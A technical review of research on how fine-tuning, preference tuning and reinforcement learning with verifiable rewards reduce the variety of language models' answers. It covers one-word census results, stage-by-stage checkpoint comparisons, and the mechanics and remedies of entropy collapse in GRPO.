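Casper and colleagues argue that a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 90% of the time and "no" the rest. If its answers varied this way, two samples would agree 82% of the time, and one user in ten would get a flat "no". If it always said "probably", the samples would always agree, and each user would learn how sure the model is.

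Whether tuning settles on "probably" rather than "yes" depends on how raters score caution. Suppose they give 1 to a confident right answer and 0 to a confident wrong one. Across many questions on which the model is 90% sure, "yes" would earn an average of 0.9, so tuning would favor "probably" only if it earned more than that. Casper and colleagues warn that raters can reward confident wrong answers, in which case tuning may settle on "yes". The model would be just as consistent, but users would no longer see any sign of doubt.

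Korbak and colleagues accept there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarization. But they note that a spread of answers can show how uncertain a model is, and that methods such as majority voting use that spread to find better answers. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a less accurate guide to whether its answers were right.

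Collapse is clearly harmful when variety is the goal. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts that required an even spread. Casper and colleagues give another example, wanting about half the doctors in a model's stories to be women. A standard reward model can't represent that preference, because it scores one reply at a time and gender balance can only be judged across many stories.

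## At which stage of training does the variety of answers shrink?

In open models with a published checkpoint for every stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually removes more variety than preference tuning does. Researchers first blamed preference tuning, partly because many of them misunderstood how OpenAI had trained one of its models.

### The first reports of mode collapse

Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which could follow instructions. Even at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time to "Are bugs real?", saying that the question has no one answer. It often gave its chosen token a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the reply, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci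 spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 made 97 much more likely than other numbers.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and added a correction. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7, which is a form of SFT. Another commenter reported hearing from OpenAI's Jan Leike that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, so text-davinci-002 could still have learned the behavior of a model trained with RLHF.

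A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. When asked for random numbers, that model didn't collapse onto 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's next-token entropy wasn't consistently higher than the tuned models'. But a commenter who had written poetry with both tuned models found text-davinci-003's output much less varied than the other's. The commenter pointed out that next-token entropy can miss this kind of repetition, since a model can vary its wording and still end every story at a wedding party.

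Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF. Both before and after RLHF, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The summaries written after RLHF were much less varied in their word sequences and in their meaning, which the researchers measured with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference.

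An initial test on general instructions found no meaningful difference either. Kirk and colleagues suspect their measures work poorly on long replies. They also found that strengthening the KL penalty, which should preserve variety, reduced it further. The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided many of these measurement problems by asking for one-word answers. Its October 2026 revision covers 105 models from more than 20 laboratories. Each model received 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each at a requested temperature of 1. A program merged plurals and spelling variants, then compared the answers by exact match, so the results don't depend on embeddings or a judge model.

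Oak made up 95% of answers about trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

People's answers are more varied. In a survey of US undergraduates from around 2004, 31% named oak first when listing trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies share. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

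The comparison is approximate because the students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave eight separate answers. But the gap remains when each model gets a single vote. On the 14 categories with full data for people, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% of the students'.

Oak was just as common when Parikh left out the instruction to use one word, so that instruction didn't cause the convergence. Models also don't simply choose the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in ordinary text, but it accounted for only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables.

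Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, a measure of how rare it is among the other models' answers:

surprisal = −log₂((n + 1) ÷ (N + V))

Here n is how many times the other models gave the answer, N is their total number of answers, and V is the number of different answers in the category. The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. An answer that makes up half of the other models' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores about 2. The models' average scores across all categories range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

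This score measures a model's agreement with other models, not with itself. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight tries, so it agreed perfectly with itself on an answer that most models don't give. Parikh measures self-agreement separately, by counting the different answers a model gives to the same prompt. Over eight tries, Phi-4 averaged about five different answers and Opus 4.5 about 1.2. The two measures correlate at 0.85 across models, partly because a model that samples more widely gives more rare answers.

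Parikh repeated the census at temperature zero to separate a model's favorite answers from the effect of random sampling. Parikh counted the setting as working only if the variety of a model's answers fell by a minimum amount, which happened for only 58 of the 105 served models. Answers from the other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward, varied about as much as before. The setting may have worked for some of these too, because the variety of a model as repetitive as Opus 4.5 could hardly fall that far.

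Some models that had given unusual answers gave conventional ones at temperature zero. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of any model, so its most likely answers were ordinary and its rare ones came from sampling. Phi-4's score dropped to 3.32 bits but was still the highest. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off.

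### The census at each training stage

Parikh also ran each prompt 20 times on open models with checkpoints from successive training stages. The table shows answer entropy in bits and, in parentheses, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' top answer. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
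| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 (23%) | 1.35 (54%) | 1.15 (58%) | 1.09 (57%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 (25%) | 1.87 (37%) | 1.49 (43%) | 1.43 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 (5%) | 2.93 (22%) | 2.88 (19%) | 3.00 (18%) |

SFT accounts for 88% of the entropy that the larger Olmo model lost and 73% of what the smaller one lost. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to 2^H equally likely answers, so the larger model went from the equivalent of about nine answers to 2.5 after SFT and 2.1 at the end. Tülu 3's entropy barely changed after SFT and rose slightly during reinforcement learning.

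Part of the first drop comes from models learning to answer at all, because the census can count a base model's off-topic continuation as another answer. To reduce this problem, Parikh examined the probabilities that the models assigned to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the larger Olmo model, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT. The top answer's share of the probability among those candidates rose from 44% to 58%, much less than its rise from 23% to 54% in the sampled answers.

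The sample size has the opposite effect on the estimate. The entropy measured in twenty samples can't exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, so it understates the variety when a model's answers are widely spread. This affects the base models most, especially Tülu 3's, whose measured entropy is already close to that limit.

Training after the base model can still greatly affect how varied the answers are. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and V3.2 in only 7. Parikh attributes the difference to the training that followed. V3.2 is the later release, so further training doesn't always make a model more repetitive.

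### Does SFT create the favorite answers?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that SFT mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics in their test. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For each topic except hope, it clearly favored one image, even though those images didn't appear in the 30 training metaphors.

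Next, they added one metaphor on each test topic to the training examples. When that metaphor used the image the model already used most often, the image appeared in 48–92% of its answers on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

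Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their data don't support the second half of that claim, because the model learned an implausible image for time after training on five to seven copies of the example. Large SFT datasets can contain many similar examples, so they could plausibly introduce a favorite answer in the same way.

"Serendipity" may be such a case. Parikh asked the larger Olmo model to pick a word about 200 times at each stage. The base model never chose "serendipity", but the SFT model chose it 14% of the time, more than any other word. The share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but in the examples that teach the model to use software tools, it is the most common output of a simulated random-word generator. Those examples may have caused the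 preference, but testing this would require training the model with and without them.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) also divide the process into two steps, using tasks that require random outputs. According to Parikh's summary, SFT fixes the model on a distribution already present in the base model, and preference tuning then settles it within that distribution. This is consistent with the census, which found the largest change at SFT.

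### Why some studies blame preference tuning

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to DPO. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a version of the Mistral 7B base model trained with SFT and then DPO. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers with similar spelling. The share of questions with all ten answers in one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

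Those percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions. The average number of groups per question fell about equally at each step, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. For Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu's results therefore show that DPO can reduce variety, but not that SFT preserves it.

Counting only complete agreement gives too much weight to the last step of a gradual change. Suppose SFT raises the probability of the most common answer from 20% to 80%, and DPO raises it to 95%. The chance that all ten samples give that answer is almost zero before SFT, 11% after SFT (0.8¹⁰) and 60% after DPO (0.95¹⁰). DPO would appear to cause most of the collapse, although SFT changed the output distribution more.

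The measured effect of each stage also depends on whether variety is measured over tokens or whole answers. In Zephyr, average token entropy fell more during DPO than during SFT, by about 0.40 bits compared with 0.17. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the variety of next-token predictions and of complete outputs.

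Comparing wording can give a different result from comparing meaning. In a larger test of a tuned Qwen3 14B model on 790 questions, Liu's spelling-based method put all ten answers in one group for 40% of the questions, while an embedding-based method did so for 79%. The spelling-based results also depend on answer length, because longer answers have more room to differ in spelling. In a test on 50 questions, the share of questions with all answers in one group fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answer length rose from 40 to 200 tokens.

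Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, show that the training data also matter. They compared three lines of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. For each prompt, they sampled 16 replies at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning, ignoring any written reasoning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

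| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL on the base model) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The developers built the Think model's SFT data from the reasoning of just two other models. They then started the Instruct model from the resulting checkpoint and trained it on SFT data from a wider range of sources. The Instruct model's 38% loss is therefore the net result of a 62% loss and a partial recovery. SFT on broader data can restore some variety, although some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a collapsed model.

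DPO reduced variety more in the Instruct model, which had more left before that stage. The stage with the largest effect can therefore depend on how much variety earlier stages removed, and it also depends on the task. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line, compared with an average of 5% across all tasks.

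Switching off the Think model's reasoning didn't bring the variety back, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the trained model, not the reasoning format. They also found that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On story prompts, the Think line's word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

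Part of the drop in variety came from models giving fewer wrong answers, which most users would welcome. When the researchers compared only correct replies, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow exact instructions, and only 38% remained on the programming benchmark MBPP.

These studies suggest that variety falls most during SFT in the Olmo models, and that DPO adds a substantial loss in some recipes. They don't establish the same order for commercial models, whose developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints. Liu found a much larger overall change in Qwen3 14B, where the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 1% in the base model to 28.5% in the tuned one, but had no intermediate checkpoints to show how much of the change occurred at each stage.

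### Longer, open-ended replies

Tuned models also repeat themselves when longer answers are allowed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 replies to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1. It measured the similarity of each pair of replies with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own replies to a prompt was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.

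When the prompt asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 replies formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Raising the temperature to 2, with a sampling method that filters out very unlikely tokens, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs usually answered different prompts. Two original metaphors about time will share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they should score higher than that even if their ideas are unrelated.

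Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested the evidence against a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* According to Parikh, 20–32% of pairs of genuinely different answers crossed the study's similarity threshold, so the raw scores exaggerate how often models repeat an idea. Parikh also reports that some of the effect survived, so the repetition isn't just an artifact of the measure.

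The objection also applies to another experiment by Fortier and colleagues, who used the same prompts and embedding model on Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and later stages raised it only modestly. A high baseline makes the 0.7 hard to interpret, but it affects every stage of the same model, so it matters less for the finding that later stages added little. Fortier and colleagues didn't include base models in this experiment, so they couldn't measure the effect of SFT itself.

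Variety does not grow in proportion to the number of models used. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, asked 16 models to interpret the same psychotherapy cases, which have no single right reading. By an embedding-based measure, the 16 models together produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct readings, compared with 1.43 from resampling a single model. The low temperature (0.4) and the fixed structure of the replies would both reduce the differences.

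Variety can also depend on the position in a reply. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2026), Yang, Li and Holtzman measure the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Token entropies of 3 bits and 1 bit correspond to branching factors of 8 and 2. Parikh cites their finding that alignment training concentrates probability most strongly at the start of a reply. A one-word answer has only a start, so the census may show a larger loss of variety than a test that averages over whole paragraphs.

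Differences in size can also complicate comparisons between models. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for answer diversity, found that larger models often give less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family, according to Parikh. The checkpoint studies avoid this problem by comparing stages of the same model.

### Are newer releases more alike?

Parikh followed six major model lines over successive releases. Answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more like those of other models, while DeepSeek's showed no steady trend. Claude's answers also became more like those of other models up to the Opus 4 models, but this partly reversed in its fifth generation. The table shows some of the scores and the average number of different answers each model gave in eight tries.

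| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Different answers in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.06 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.29 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 1.5 |

Claude's reversal had little to do with self-agreement. Sonnet 5.5 gives much less conventional answers than Opus 4.5 but repeats them almost as reliably. Claude Sonnet 5 (1.19 bits) and Fable 5.1 (1.30 bits) stayed near the bottom of the range, so the whole generation did not change.

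Across all six lines, later releases had somewhat lower surprisal, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and score. But that calculation mixes flagship models with smaller, faster ones, as with the two Gemini models in the table. When Parikh compared releases only within the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which isn't clearly different from zero. Surprisal still fell within tiers for four lines (GPT, Grok, Gemini's Flash models and Qwen's flagships), but the pattern doesn't hold for newer models in general.

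## How does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lower entropy?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowers entropy mainly because it tends to reward replies the model already writes often. The effect depends on the prompt. In the Olmo models, reinforcement learning barely changed one-word answers and reduced variety only slightly on average across 15 tasks. On the mathematics problems a model trains on, however, token entropy can fall almost to zero within 50 steps.

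### The GRPO training loop

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of replies to the same problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each reply and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average to get the reply's advantage.
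4. It raises the probability of every token in the replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in the rest.

The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

All the tokens in a reply share one advantage, whether or not they affected the result. If the replies in a group are all correct or all wrong, their advantages are all zero and the group has no effect on the model.

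RLVR often omits the KL penalty used in preference tuning, so nothing in its objective favors keeping more than one correct solution.

### One exact step

Suppose a model has two correct solutions to a problem, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with a probability of 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.6 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.4. (Dividing by the standard deviation would multiply all three by the same factor, so this example leaves it out.)

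The model turns a score, called a logit, for each solution into a probability. In an exact policy-gradient step, each logit changes by the learning rate times the solution's probability times its advantage:

| Solution | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit ÷ learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| Rare, correct | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

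The common correct solution gains probability three times as fast as the rare one, although both earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues described this feedback loop.

In practice, GRPO learns from random groups of replies instead of exact probabilities, which puts rare solutions at a further disadvantage. If the rare correct solution has a 10% probability, a group of eight replies has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of not containing it. When that happens, the rare solution's logit does not change, while the common solution's logit usually rises.

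Repeating the exact step many times, with a small learning rate, gives these results:

| Stage | Common, correct | Rare, correct | Wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.30 bits |
| Wrong solution down to 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.92 bits |
| Wrong solution down to 1% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.32 bits |

The rare correct solution ends up less likely than it started. Almost all the probability that the wrong solution loses goes to the correct solution that was already more likely.

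### The covariance result

Entropy doesn't fall at every step of this example. It rises at first, because the most likely solution is wrong and training takes probability away from it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula that predicts the direction of the change:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

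Here η is the learning rate, π is the probability of a token (or a whole reply), and A is its advantage. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step. Raising a token's logit by a small amount changes entropy by that amount times

π × (−log π − H)

where H is the current entropy. This is positive for tokens that are rarer than average and negative for common ones. A policy-gradient step changes each logit by η × π × A. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up the results for all the tokens gives the covariance formula.

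At the start of the worked example, the covariance is about −0.08, so entropy rises. The predicted rise is about 0.012 bits at a learning rate of 0.1. Once the common correct solution becomes the most likely of the three, high probability goes with high advantage, and entropy falls. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the same rule for whole replies, where rewarding likely replies sharpens the distribution and rewarding unlikely ones flattens it.

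Cui and colleagues measured both sides of the formula while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell quickly, and then settled at a lower but still positive level. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's most likely replies were usually right, than on hard ones.

The formula assumes that training can adjust each logit separately, but in a real model the logits depend on shared parameters, so one update affects many of them. The approximation still works well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The covariance formula predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The paper used the logit changes that had actually occurred, so the test confirms how those changes affect entropy but not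 why training produces them.

### Does a model trade entropy for accuracy?

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relationship between entropy and test performance:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on the test problems, H is average token entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If a is 20 points and b is 70, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The curve therefore implies a maximum accuracy of b − a, reached at zero entropy.

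The experiments trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The curve fitted more than 200 data points with two constants. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for the same model, and the constants changed smoothly with model size.

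This is good evidence that the curve can help forecast a run, but it doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, however they are related. The main runs also used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other groups have seen different patterns with other models and data.

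Later experiments showed that accuracy can rise without a lasting drop in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial value. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and stayed near that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, kept rising and ended higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed.

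Jin and colleagues also found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied by benchmark. It was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, +0.63 on an instruction-following one, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. The ceiling in the original curve is therefore a limit of one training method rather than of the model itself.

### Which tokens drive the collapse?

Because every token in a reply has the same advantage, a single reply can contain updates that raise entropy and others that lower it. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, sort the updates into four kinds:

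| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Lowers entropy | Raises entropy |
| Negative advantage | Raises entropy | Lowers entropy |

Most of the tokens a model writes are ones to which it assigned a high probability. Training therefore mostly reinforces likely tokens when a reply succeeds, which lowers entropy, and mostly suppresses them when a reply fails, which raises it. This fits the conclusion of Jin and colleagues, from theory and experiments, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. They were able to control entropy by changing the weight of those tokens in training.

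Entropy falls only if success tends to go with common tokens, as in the covariance result. Luo and colleagues prove that if advantages were unrelated to how common the tokens were, the effects on entropy would cancel out on average, because each rare token has a larger effect. The frequency of common tokens is therefore not enough to explain the fall.

The opposing effects nearly cancel in practice too. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that tokens' contributions to the covariance averaged 0.003. The half of the tokens with the highest values averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

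In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated throughout training how much each token's update would change entropy, and added up the increases and decreases separately. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the decreases clearly outweighed the increases for about 50 steps, while entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. The net change then approached zero because there was little entropy left to lose.

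GRPO commonly makes several updates from one batch of replies, so the later updates use replies from a slightly outdated model. Xu and colleagues found almost the same entropy collapse when they made only one update per batch, so outdated replies aren't necessary for it. But they can speed it up. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch, and entropy fell faster with more updates. The extra updates also raised rewards on the training problems but improved average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than a point.

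Jin and colleagues found that less varied training problems also usually led to lower entropy. They compared sets of the same size, chosen either at random or from clusters of similar problems. Entropy also fell on prompts unlike the training problems, but by less, which may help explain why reinforcement learning had such a small effect on the one-word prompts given to the Olmo models.

### Lower entropy and worse calibration

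Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones, so its probabilities helped indicate whether an answer was right. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average token probability of both correct and incorrect replies and narrowed the gap between them, which made the model's confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

They repeated the training with an entropy penalty and with two sizes of entropy bonus. The run with the penalty had the lowest entropy and the most overconfidence, while the run with the larger bonus had the highest entropy and the least overconfidence. Four runs of one model are limited evidence, but they changed entropy deliberately, so it is unlikely that entropy and overconfidence just happened to change at the same time.

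### What the remedies reveal about the cause

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move each token's probability. By default, it ignores further increases once the probability has grown by 20% and further decreases once it has shrunk by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the limit applies, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The upper limit therefore slows the growth of rare tokens' probabilities in successful replies, which would otherwise raise entropy.

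A common remedy for entropy collapse, clip-higher, raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. Entropy rose when Jin and colleagues tried this. Loosening the lower limit to 28% made the collapse worse, because training could reduce the probability of rare tokens in failed replies further. Tightening it to 12% made the collapse milder. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes the same pattern mathematically.

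Clipping isn't the root cause of entropy collapse, though. Entropy still collapsed when Jin and colleagues removed clipping, although less than with the default clipping limits. It also collapsed in Xu and colleagues' single-update runs, where clipping never applied.

Cui and colleagues' method, KL-Cov, penalizes changes only to the tokens with the highest covariance. These made up 0.2% of tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Even so, when entropy plateaued under plain GRPO, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times as high. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the larger one. This is the best evidence that high-covariance tokens cause the entropy collapse, because penalizing changes to them stops it.

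Broader measures worked less well in the same study. A KL penalty on every token kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy. A small entropy bonus had little effect, while a large one made entropy explode. The one setting that stabilized entropy didn't beat the other methods.

Xu and colleagues instead rebalanced the updates. If L is the total of the decreases in entropy and I is the total of the increases, their method computes

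λ = (L − I) ÷ (L + I)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If L is 6 and I is 4, λ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8. In their runs λ averaged only about 0.001, so a tiny correction was usually enough. Luo and colleagues predict this for long replies and large batches. Their own method gives extra weight to rare tokens in successful replies whenever entropy drops below a target, and it held entropy near that target for more than 5,000 steps in 7-billion-parameter models.

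Rebalancing also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 52.4%, from 50.1% with single-update GRPO. Ordinary GRPO, with eight updates per batch, reached 45.5%. Entropy collapsed in both GRPO runs, so the differences in the number of updates and the learning rate affected accuracy more than preventing the collapse did.

None of these remedies is fully reliable. Clip-Cov, a relative of KL-Cov, ignores some high-covariance tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports that Clip-Cov slowed some collapses but did not prevent them. Yu and colleagues saw a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fall from 60.8% to 0.2% on the MATH500 benchmark within 400 steps, as its replies grew until they hit the length limit.

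### Token entropy, solutions and final answers

The entropy in these studies is an average over tokens, and it can fall because a model stops making mistakes, settles on one way of phrasing a solution, or loses a whole method of solving the problem. Some tokens also contribute more to the average than others. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", consistently have higher entropy.

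Yu and colleagues separate some of these effects by calculating entropy over whole replies:

H(reply) = H(outcome) + p × H(correct replies) + (1 − p) × H(wrong replies)

Here p is the chance of a correct reply, and H(outcome) is the uncertainty about whether the reply is correct. In the worked example, total entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.32 bits. About 91% of that fall came from the first term, H(outcome), because the model's accuracy improved from 40% to 99%. But entropy among the correct solutions also fell, from 0.81 to 0.24 bits, which is a large loss of variety that the total obscures.

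If both correct solutions end in the same number, the chance that two samples agree on the final answer rises from 52% to 98%. It would rise by the same amount if the two solutions had stayed in their original proportions. A rise in agreement therefore doesn't show that a model has lost any solution methods, and separate tests are needed to measure how much real reasoning models agree on their answers.

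Yu and colleagues tested whether total entropy is a useful guide by using six versions of RLVR to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems. They used a model to group correct replies by method, and checked it against human judgements. The table shows some results for the smaller Qwen2.5 model on MATH500. "Methods retained" is the effective number of correct methods after training as a share of the number before training.

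| Training | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Right at least once in 64 tries | Methods retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |

GTPO, another variant of GRPO, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its accuracy with greedy decoding was only slightly below the others'. Clip-Cov also finished with some of the lowest entropy, but it had the best accuracy and kept 96% of its methods. KL-Cov kept more entropy later in training but did no better. Yu and colleagues conclude that high entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results.

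Xu and colleagues' results support the second half of that conclusion. Their run with a standard entropy bonus ended with rapidly growing entropy, but it solved only 50.1% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 tries, while the GRPO run whose entropy collapsed solved 59.8%.

One reason is that much of the entropy is in failed attempts. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong replies to the same questions. The wrong replies had higher average token entropy in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was clear in ten. Preserving entropy may therefore preserve the model's uncertainty in wrong replies.

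The number of methods retained tracked success over 64 tries more closely, with rank correlations of 0.81 among six 3-billion-parameter models and 1.00 among five 7-billion-parameter models. These correlations come from very few models, all from one family and with one training run each. The models also lost fairly little variety, and even the worst run kept 84% of its methods.

### Solution mode collapse

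Losses can be much larger on problems with many correct solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks each reply and identifies which solution it contains, without relying on a judge model or on similarities in wording. Its five kinds of task include coloring a graph, writing a short Python function and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits.

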